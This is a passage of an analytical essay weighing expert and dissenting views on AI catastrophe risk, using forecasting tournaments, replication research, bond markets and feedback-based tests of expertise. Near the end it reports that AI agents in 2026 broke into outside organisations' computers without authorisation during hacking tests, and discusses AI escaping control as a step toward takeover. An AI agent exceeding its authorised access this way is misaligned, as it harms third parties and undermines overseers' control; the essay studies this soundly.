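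The reason sceptics underestimate AI is less clear. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics were somewhat attached to the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If that were a general bias, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament should have underestimated green technology too, but they overestimated it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Expecting slow change made the superforecasters less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about hydrogen. A worried person therefore needs a further reason to think that the risk of catastrophe is more like AI benchmarks than like the price of hydrogen.

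The link from underestimating progress to underestimating danger is also weak. In the tournament, people who forecast more accurately were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks, though the accuracy scores covered all 38 questions with known answers, many of them unrelated to AI. In the 2023 debates, the two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%.

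The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Yet the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, against the worried group's 40%. Severe harm here includes large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. If the sceptics are wrong about speed, much of the harm they expect after 2100 might come before then. This is the best reason to think that the trend account affects their estimates of risk. But the sceptics also expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals less often, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and had more faith in society's response, and a faster trend would not correct any of these views.

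The sceptics are right that the worried group relies more on abstract reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. A long argument can fail at any step. If each of six steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, a conclusion that needs all six is only 26% likely. But nobody seems to have tested whether people who trust such arguments forecast worse, and the researchers list this among the questions still to study. The worried group also argued from history, pointing out that large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread around the world.

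Apocalyptic thinking is the weakest of the four accounts. Many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world, but anyone who warns of a catastrophe could be accused of apocalyptic thinking, including an astronomer who has found an asteroid on course for the Earth. The 2023 study didn't test this account directly, though six worried participants lowered their estimates during the study. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. People who hold apocalyptic beliefs should find good news less persuasive, so these answers are evidence against the account, but very weak evidence because they came from only three people.

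### Scoring the four claims

The median AI researcher surveyed already accepts the serious-risk claim, so its supporters mainly have to explain why superforecasters give such low figures. They can say that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. This explanation is specific and has held up in several checks, but it would be much stronger if the more accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also been more worried.

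Defenders of near-certain doom have to explain the errors of worried experts as well as those of sceptics. The worried participants in 2023 knew the arguments and expected rapid progress, so neither of the usual accounts of the sceptics' error applies to them. Their median estimate was still only 20%, though this was for the overall risk by 2100. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that experts shade their estimates towards other people's, as Hinton did. If so, experts' independent impressions should be more alarming than their published figures, which a survey could check. But Hinton's own impression, "above 50%", is still some way from near-certainty. The remaining explanation is something like Frances's E5, that Yudkowsky and Soares have judged the shared evidence better than almost everyone else who has studied it. This claim makes few predictions that anyone could check soon.

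The claim that the risk is negligible also does badly. Its defenders' better explanation of the experts' error, that they rely on abstract arguments, is untested, and the charge of apocalyptic thinking is too easy to make. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is at least 12 times lower than the median forecast of the sceptics in the 2023 study. Those sceptics didn't rely on abstract arguments and showed no sign of apocalyptic thinking, so he would need a separate explanation of their error. Many of them thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one said that the sceptics would regard a 1% risk as high.

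The trend account directly addresses what is in dispute about short timelines. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at limited cost. The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

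Repeated errors in the same direction are good evidence that the panel's date is too late, and might reasonably justify doubling or tripling the odds on short timelines. But the claim is true only if the experts are wrong by more than a decade, and most of their measured errors concern benchmarks, which leave out much of what professionals do. The experts are also correcting themselves, since both they and the superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. A dissenter defending a date in the early 2030s should say which kinds of intellectual work the experts wrongly expect to be hard to automate, and predict when AI will be able to do each.

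## Asking who would gain by correcting the error

The man who thinks the drug trials left out heavy drinkers also has to explain why no specialist has already pointed this out. Perhaps no specialist would gain by doing so. Under the incentive test, a claim that experts are wrong is more credible if no expert who noticed the error would gain by pointing it out.

To apply the test, he should first list who could notice the omission, including anyone who reads the trial reports. He should then ask what each of them would gain or lose by publishing it. The manufacturer would lose sales, but a company with a competing drug would gain customers. Finally, he should ask who would act on the news. Regulators could demand a warning, and hospitals could switch drugs. If a competitor exists and has stayed silent, drinkers are probably not at special risk. If the drug is an old one that many firms sell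 cheaply, perhaps no firm would earn enough to pay for a study, so the silence is only weak evidence that drinkers are safe.

Yudkowsky bases his version of the test on financial markets. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. If enough people do this, the price falls. Nobody can sell a particular house short. In his example, a town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are convinced that prices only rise. Ten thousand fund managers expect a crash, but all they can do is refuse to buy, so the houses stay overpriced. An underpriced house would sell at once. A dissenter should therefore ask whether anyone could profit from correcting an error in the direction he alleges.

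Research has a similar problem, because a project needs both a researcher and a funder. Suppose researchers want citations and funders want prestige. If a life-saving project offers prestige but few citations, one unselfish researcher can get it done. If it offers neither, an unselfish researcher and an unselfish funder have to find each other. Yudkowsky thought brighter lights for winter depression might have gone untested for reasons like these. But a reader later pointed out that someone had already tried them and written about it online, so failing to find a test is weak evidence that nobody has done one.

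### Mistaken beliefs and bad policies

A hospital may keep using a poor procedure because changing it is nobody's job, even though most of its doctors know a better one. Someone who recommends the better procedure disagrees with the hospital's policy but not with expert opinion, so she needs no special justification for thinking she is right.

Many well-known complaints about incentives show that institutions can fail to act on what experts know. For example, bad incentives kept Omegaven from most of the infants who needed it, even though Boston Children's Hospital was already supplying it. Such cases don't show that experts' beliefs are often wrong. To tell whether experts are mistaken or institutions are failing to act on what they know, a dissenter can ask experts what they think in private, or see how they bet.

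### How well research corrects itself

Psychologists and economists have done this on a large scale. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments published in the two journals between 2010 and 2015. They used samples about five times larger on average, and the original researchers reviewed the replication plans. Thirteen of the 21 replications (62%) found a significant effect in the same direction, and the average effect was about half the original size.

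Before the results were known, other researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so the price of a contract served as an estimate of the probability that the study would replicate. Camerer and colleagues found that their beliefs were strongly related to the outcomes. An outsider who rejected one of the findings that failed to replicate would have contradicted a leading journal, but many experts might also have bet against that finding.

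Later work supports this. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%), drawn from 164 papers, replicated. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the rate by paper as 49%. Two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted the results correctly 76% and 78% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Three automated methods did not predict them consistently.

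Weak findings can keep attracting citations even if experts can often spot them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers from three replication projects. The papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than the others, and the gap persisted after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though their data can't test this.

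Other studies of citations found some correction:

| Study | Papers followed | What happened after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* | 98 psychology articles from 2008 | Citations fell 5–9% relative to successful replications, which could be chance |
| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) | 228 psychology papers | Citations fell 14% on average, and the decline grew over time |
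| *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* | Four prominent psychology findings | Favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly |

The 14% decline is more convincing than the finding of no clear change because it comes from a larger sample, but it is still small for a result that failed to replicate. Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief, since researchers often cite a paper in passing. Psychologists may have changed their methods more than their citations. Von Hippel says in *When Does Science Self-Correct?* that a growing number of psychology journals require researchers to state their hypotheses in advance and publish their data.

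A leading scientist can also discourage challenges without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active, with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6% more. Within five years, these other researchers had made up for the whole decline. Their contributions to the most-cited 1% of papers rose by about 38%, and they drew on work from outside the subfield.

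Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. But in some subfields, fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators held positions with control over funding or publication. The study doesn't show that the stars were wrong, because a new direction can be fruitful without refuting the old one. The researchers also warn against applying the result to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics.

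The evidence suggests that errors last longest when a result is exciting and when correcting it earns little credit and means challenging a respected leader. Errors also last longer when few people can check them. In the 2026 project, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. But almost all these replications concern single findings, and a consensus usually rests on many studies. If half the papers in a sample fail to replicate, that doesn't mean half of all consensuses are wrong.

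### Keeping the test honest

Any explanation of why experts are wrong, including one based on incentives, is weak evidence if it would fit every field equally well. Researchers had reasons to publish striking results in all 164 papers, yet about half replicated. The forecasters beat chance by judging how the papers differed.

A dissenter should do the same. Before blaming incentives, she can write down the best story for the opposite conclusion and see whether it is equally convincing. If she says a manufacturer's money has biased research on a drug, she should expect independent studies to find more harm than the manufacturer's studies do. She should also consider her own incentives, since an outsider can win attention by attacking experts and rarely loses a job by being wrong.

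The blog Bayesian Investor adds that if average voters could easily see how to fix an institution, someone would probably have fixed it already. So Lewis's question, "How are you better?", applies here too.

### Who gains from opinions about AI risk

AI companies have a reason to play down danger, because talk of it could frighten customers and lead to costly regulation. Many of their employees own shares, which gives them the same incentive. But safety organisations raise money from worried donors, and alarming predictions attract readers. A company can also benefit from warnings that make its product sound powerful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This supports his argument that politics moves too slowly, but it could also help sell AI models.

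Rules can favour established companies too. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on such models. He instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown might improve safety, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

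Since there are interests on both sides, statements that go against the speaker's own interests are more informative. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

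Signing looks like a statement against interest, because slower progress could make the signatories' shares less valuable, but they probably risked little. They asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day. Their staff therefore had little to fear from management. A company also loses much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone.

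Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. That commitment is the best evidence of sincerity in the proposal, because evaluators might find something embarrassing. The other two steps would restrain competitors as well.

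Sceptics had already questioned Amodei's motives. Quartz described an essay he published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the familiar charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position or slow his competitors, and sees a genuine sense of obligation in Amodei's writing. Readers can look at what his proposals would cost Anthropic, since his tone can't settle the question.

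Some individuals have risked more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By his own account, he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. His willingness to lose the shares is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people can be mistaken.

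### What interest rates imply

Investors would gain a lot by correctly predicting transformative AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that such a prediction should show up in long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A simple version of the relationship is

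r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and h is the annual chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the interest rate is 3%. Raising expected growth to 10% would raise the rate to 11%, and a 5% annual chance of extinction would raise it from 3% to 8%. Long-term rates were low in early 2023, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction from AI in the next 30 years.

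Investors can profit from correcting an error about AI risk by selling bonds short. If the real rate rises from 2% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about 44% of its value. But the short seller benefits only if other investors change their minds while he can still spend the money, which may never happen if the catastrophe he expects is sudden.

The formula also assumes that investors are certain about growth. Suppose instead they see a probability p that everyone will be either dead or so rich that a bond's payment hardly matters before it matures in T years. They still value the payment in the remaining cases, so the bond's price should fall by at most the fraction p. The annual rate then rises by no more than −ln(1 − p)/T.

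| Probability of extinction or enormous wealth before the bond matures | Largest rise, 10-year bond | Largest rise, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 30 points | 10 points |

Inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds yielded about 1% to 2.5% from 2023 to 2025. Investors therefore put the chance of such an upheaval within ten years far below 50%. They could easily have put it at a few per cent, because a chance that small would move rates less than government borrowing and central banks can.

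*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond markets reacted to major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Growing belief in an imminent transformation should have raised yields. But prices respond to surprises, so yields could also fall if investors had expected an even better model. And because there were few releases to study, other news may explain part of the movement.

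### Incentives and the four claims

The serious-risk claim does fairly well on this test. AI researchers have careers to protect, yet the median respondent in the latest survey gave a 10% chance of disaster, which is hard to explain as self-interest. Superforecasters, who have less at stake in AI, gave much lower figures, so incentives don't strongly favour the claim. Interest rates provide almost no evidence for or against it, because Toby Ord's one-in-ten risk, spread over a hundred years, would raise them by only about 0.1 percentage points.

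Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that employees who thought doom nearly certain would have to give up good jobs, so few would admit it. That may explain silence inside the companies, but not why Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, puts the risk much lower. Bond prices can't directly test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because investors may doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon.

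Supporters of the negligible-risk claim have to explain why rich companies haven't convincingly refuted the danger, even though they would benefit from doing so. Perhaps nobody can refute a prediction about machines that don't exist yet. Supporters can dismiss executives' warnings as marketing, but that is a less convincing response to Yoshua Bengio, an academic with no AI model to sell. Low interest rates don't support the claim either, because they are equally compatible with a 5% risk this century.

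The incentive test mostly counts against claims of short timelines. AI companies raise money by promising rapid progress, so their forecasts should carry less weight. Bond investors can lose heavily by ignoring a real transformation, yet they appear not to expect one. Their disbelief might reasonably halve the odds that AI both arrives by the early 2030s and quickly causes explosive economic growth. It is much weaker evidence against AI arriving by then if businesses would take another decade or two to put it to use.

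## Looking for fast and checkable feedback

Under the feedback test, experts deserve more deference when they quickly and clearly learn whether their judgements were right. An investor who bets against a bond can see every day whether the price is moving her way, but a doctor who trusts a drug may never find out that she was wrong. If the drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000 and she prescribes it to 300 people, there is a 74% chance that it harms none of them. Years of experience could easily leave her more confident in a dangerous drug.

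### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper, asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for skilled judgement:

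- **A regular environment.** The situation contains reliable cues to what is happening or what will happen next.
- **A chance to learn the cues.** People practise for a long time and get rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Some neonatal intensive care nurses met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders get faster feedback than nurses but have almost no reliable cues, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

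Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

Confidence can't replace feedback. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, so several weak reports that repeat one another can be very convincing. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that predictions people make with 90% confidence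 typically come true about 70% of the time.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of many professions and found that experience had produced real expertise in some but not in others.

| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, livestock judges, soil judges, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

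The successful professions tended to be those in which outcomes were predictable, people had plenty of experience and good feedback, and the things they judged didn't change during the judgment. An admissions officer, by contrast, never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

The table is a better guide to tasks than to people. Auditors may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have uneven skills and often can't tell where their expertise ends. Someone deciding whether to defer should therefore ask what feedback the experts get on the kind of judgement in dispute.

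Political forecasting is the best-known failure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years collecting experts' predictions about world events and published the results in 2005. The experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible, because history depends on accidents such as the sex of the embryo that became Hitler.

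This is slightly overstated. In Tetlock's study, simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts, so the events were partly predictable. Tetlock also used later tournaments to identify superforecasters, who do well on political questions that mostly have answers within about a year. Skill at predicting political events probably declines gradually the further away the events are.

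### Applying the test to both sides

Poor feedback weakens the experts' claim to deference, but it usually weakens the dissenter's claim to know better as well. The man who thinks a drug 70% likely to damage the liver may learn that specialists rarely find out whether estimates like their 10% were right. This is a reason to give them less weight, but he has had no feedback on such estimates either. He would do better to give each side a weight of 0.2 and the remaining 0.6 to the base rate. If 5% of new drugs harm the liver, the result is

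0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 19%

He ends up slightly further from his own impression than the 22% he reached by mostly trusting the specialists.

Research on clinical judgement supports relying on base rates and simple formulas when feedback is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in only 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. The usual remedy for unreliable experts is therefore a formula, which at least applies weak cues consistently. An amateur's intuition has the same faults as a professional's and is based on less knowledge.

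A dissenter can still gain an advantage by testing the claim itself. This gives feedback on the claim, which shows whether it is true, rather than feedback on skill, which shows how often a person's judgements of a certain kind turn out to be right. Weather forecasters get so much feedback on skill that people can reasonably trust tomorrow's forecast before anyone can check it. Even someone with no record can get feedback on a claim. For example, a patient who knows little about medicine can find out whether a cream clears her rash. Experts with an excellent record may be wrong about her rash, and if she tests the cream properly, the result should count for more than their record.

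### Very bright lights for winter depression

Yudkowsky got fast, checkable feedback when he put up 130 light bulbs to treat his wife's winter depression. The result would be visible within weeks, and it could be compared with years of earlier winters, including attempts with a light box. Suppose a third of her winters would be mild without an effective treatment and 80% would be mild with one. Assuming the winters are independent, the chance of two mild ones in a row is 64% if the lights work and 11% if they don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of the lights.

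The real ratio is probably lower. People tend to try a new remedy after an unusually bad spell, which would often have passed without it. The effort and hope that went into the lights could also have improved her mood. She could have distinguished the effect of the lights from the passing of a bad spell by tossing a coin at the start of each fortnight, for six fortnights, to decide which of the two weeks to have the lights on. If the lights did nothing, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that she felt better in the lit week all six times. She would still know when the lights were on, so this test wouldn't rule out the effect of hope.

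A rough answer was good enough for deciding whether to keep the lights. But *Book Review* (2017), a post about Yudkowsky's book, treats his success as the discovery of a better cure than the research community was recommending. One patient isn't enough evidence for that claim, especially since Yudkowsky chose her case as an example after seeing the result.

Sandkühler and colleagues took the idea for their randomised trial from the book, and Yudkowsky helped them raise the money. Their patients began with an average of 27 points on a symptom scale. After four weeks, those with bright rooms had improved by an average of 11.6 points and those with light boxes by 13.2, and about a fifth of each group had almost no symptoms left. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in improvement runs from about 3 points in favour of the bright rooms to about 6 in favour of the boxes, so the trial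 was too small to show which treatment is better, as Sandkühler and her colleagues acknowledge.

In the bright rooms, the bulbs hung much further from patients' eyes than a light box sits, so the light reaching the eye averaged 1,400 to 1,800 lux, compared with 10,000 for a box at the right distance. Patients in the brighter half of the rooms improved by 16.7 points and those in the dimmer half by 8.9. This supports Yudkowsky's idea that more light works better, but brightness depended on the size of the room and where patients hung the bulbs rather than on random assignment, and patients who set the bulbs up more carefully may have differed in other ways.

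Individual reports were more dramatic than the averages. In a comment on the post *preprint is out 100 000 lumens to treat seasonal affective*, someone who said he had taken part in the trial reported that he had not felt depressed on a single day when he used the lights correctly. He dated this to the winter of 2019/2020, a year before the trial treated anyone. He may have mistyped the year, but an account from memory is weaker feedback than symptoms patients record as they go along.

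Yudkowsky's idea was also less neglected than the story suggests. Sandkühler and colleagues list four earlier studies of bright rooms for winter depression, all in clinics and with patients staying for two hours at most. In *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, 13 of 24 treated patients improved by at least half, compared with none of 24 in the control group. Sandkühler and her colleagues suspect that nobody had tested all-day treatment at home because so much light was too expensive before cheap LEDs, in which case poor incentives may have played little part.

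### A $25 bet on the Higgs boson

Yudkowsky's lost bet on the Higgs boson gave him much clearer feedback than the lights did. The question had a yes-or-no answer that physicists would agree on, and he couldn't explain away the loss. He decided that physicists could predict new particles better than he had thought, became more willing to believe in dark matter and dark energy, and stopped making such bets.

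The bet also shows how to work out what to learn from losing. If the particle was equally likely to be anywhere in the possible range, then once physicists had searched the first 90% without finding it, the odds that it existed were a tenth of what they had been. Betting against it at even money therefore made sense only for someone whose initial odds were below about 10 to 1 in its favour.

Yudkowsky recommends adjusting sharply after such a result, but this one justified only a moderate change. One theory is that physicists are right about 95% of such particles, and another is that they are right about 50%. Given that most of the range was already empty, the discovery was about seven times as likely on the first theory. But the empty range had itself been nearly four times as likely on the second. Together, the search and the discovery favour the first theory by a factor of only 1.9, which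 is 95% divided by 50%. Someone who considers only the discovery will therefore raise their opinion of physicists too much.

Feedback on economic policy is usually harder to interpret. *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of Yudkowsky's book, reports that Japan's economy grew by 2.3% after its central bank began creating money on the scale he favoured. This supported his view, but nobody can check how the economy would have done without the policy. He also admits that the test was unfair to his critics, because governments mostly adopt ideas that already have prestigious supporters.

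### What AI forecasters can learn from events

Human extinction can't provide useful feedback, since nobody would be left to learn from it, and its absence provides very little. If one estimate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, spread evenly over 75 years, and another puts it at almost zero, ten safe years would lower the odds that the first is right rather than the second by only about 4%. If most of the danger comes after someone builds superintelligence, safe years before then would be even weaker evidence against the higher estimate.

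The steps in the argument for catastrophe are easier to check.

| Premise | Where feedback comes from | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon match or exceed people at most intellectual work. | Benchmarks, and the length of tasks AI can do | Fast and fairly clear |
| AI systems will act in ways their developers didn't intend. | Experiments and accidents | Fast, but people disagree about what it means |
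| People will fail to notice or correct this in time. | How companies and governments respond to accidents | Slow, and only from weaker systems |
| The result will be permanent disaster. | None before the event | None |

The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biology and nuclear weapons, made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions with early answers. For questions such as extinction by 2100, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This is a clever substitute for feedback, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

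The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Participants on both sides later complained about the quality of the debate. One said that only about a third of his group had joined in, and another that most of the worried participants knew little about machine learning.

The institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress on all four measures.

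| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score it reached on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

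Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 4, and together they probably favour it by only a little more. All four depended heavily on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. Across all the questions with known answers, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

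In 2026, the experts on the institute's newer panel were still underestimating how fast AI would improve. Forecasters who learn well from feedback should find AI slower than they expected about as often as faster. People worried about AI risk have made the same mistake. *Inadequacy and Modesty* mentions that Yudkowsky lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

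The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the opposite direction. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. People grading their own qualitative predictions have a lot of room to be generous, but the numerical result is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

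The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027 and humans at all intellectual work by the end of that year. If events moved at 65% of the predicted speed, these dates would shift to about spring 2028 and mid-2029. Even these later dates would fit the short-timelines claim. But one year of results can't show that the pace will stay the same, and the scenario's later steps depend on AI speeding up AI research, which is much harder to predict than the next year's benchmark scores.

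### What the incidents of 2026 confirm

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during tests of their hacking ability. The incidents confirm that present training and safeguards don't reliably keep capable agents within the limits people set, and that agents can do harm outside a test. They also show that developers can misjudge how well they have isolated a system.

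The incidents don't confirm that the agents had lasting goals of their own or wanted power. An agent told to find weaknesses in computers may break into the wrong ones because it pursues its task too single-mindedly, or because engineers set up the test badly. The incidents also don't show that people couldn't stop a more capable system. The companies discovered the break-ins and paused some of their work to improve safeguards. But OpenAI reported further incidents afterwards, so the response is only weak evidence that companies can correct such problems in time.

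People who see AI as an agent that may escape control had predicted behaviour of this sort, and it fits less well with the view that AI is simply a tool. But many security engineers who have no fear of extinction would also have expected trouble from testing an agent with hacking skills in a badly isolated environment. The incidents might justify doubling the odds that advanced AI will be difficult to control. They should raise the odds of extinction by less, because the argument for extinction also depends on the later premises in the table.

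### From near-term accuracy to long-range trust

Kahneman and Klein give a good reason to be cautious about trusting views on catastrophe from people who have been right about AI benchmarks, though such people often expect that trust. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, which builds their confidence, but the feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. Their skill at short-term judgements can therefore make them overconfident about long-term ones. Larrick and Feiler likewise report that expertise in one area rarely carries over to another.

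The most direct check is the 2022 tournament, where participants' accuracy showed no link with their worry about long-term risks. With only 38 questions, though, luck could have hidden a weak link. A better check will be possible after 2030, when the institute can see whether the people who did well on the early questions also did well on those resolved in 2030.

How far to trust forecasters' long-term predictions because their short-term ones were right depends on whether the same cause drives both outcomes. Suppose one forecaster expects the length of task that AI can complete to double every four months, and another expects it to double every seven months. After six months, they predict growth by factors of 2.8 and 1.8, a difference that a good measurement can detect. After five years, the factors are about 33,000 and 380. If the trend continues, a year of results can settle much of their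 disagreement about the distant future.

A record of correct short-term predictions can't show that a trend will continue, and it is weak evidence on questions that depend on something other than the trend. Someone who correctly predicted AI's mathematics scores has earned some trust about when AI will do a mathematician's job, but much less about whether a superintelligent system would want to harm people or whether governments would act in time. Anyone who wants that trust should also make short-term predictions about those matters, such as how often agents will disobey instructions as they become more capable, and whether new safeguards will reduce the number of incidents.

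### How the four claims do

This test modestly favours the serious-risk claim. Nobody gets feedback on the chance of extinction, so neither superforecasters nor AI experts deserve much deference about it, and a dissenter can't easily claim to know better than both. But events have supported the claim's premises that AI would improve quickly and would be hard to keep within limits. The remaining uncertainty is a reason against extreme probabilities, and the claim requires a probability of only a few per cent.

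Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at controlling superintelligence, because failure would kill the people who might have learned from it. If so, engineers can't rely on trial and error, which is a strong reason to fear that they will fail. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't use trial and error to check their near-certain prediction of doom either. No one who tries to judge how a superintelligence would behave meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and people who don't meet them are seldom justified in being almost sure.

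The negligible-risk claim has the same problem. A forecaster would need tens of thousands of predictions with known outcomes to find out whether events she gives a 0.01% chance happen that rarely. Nobody has such a record for disasters caused by new technologies, so LeCun's figure can't rest on tested forecasting skill. The incidents of 2026 also count slightly against his claim, because they make AI look harder to control than he has suggested.

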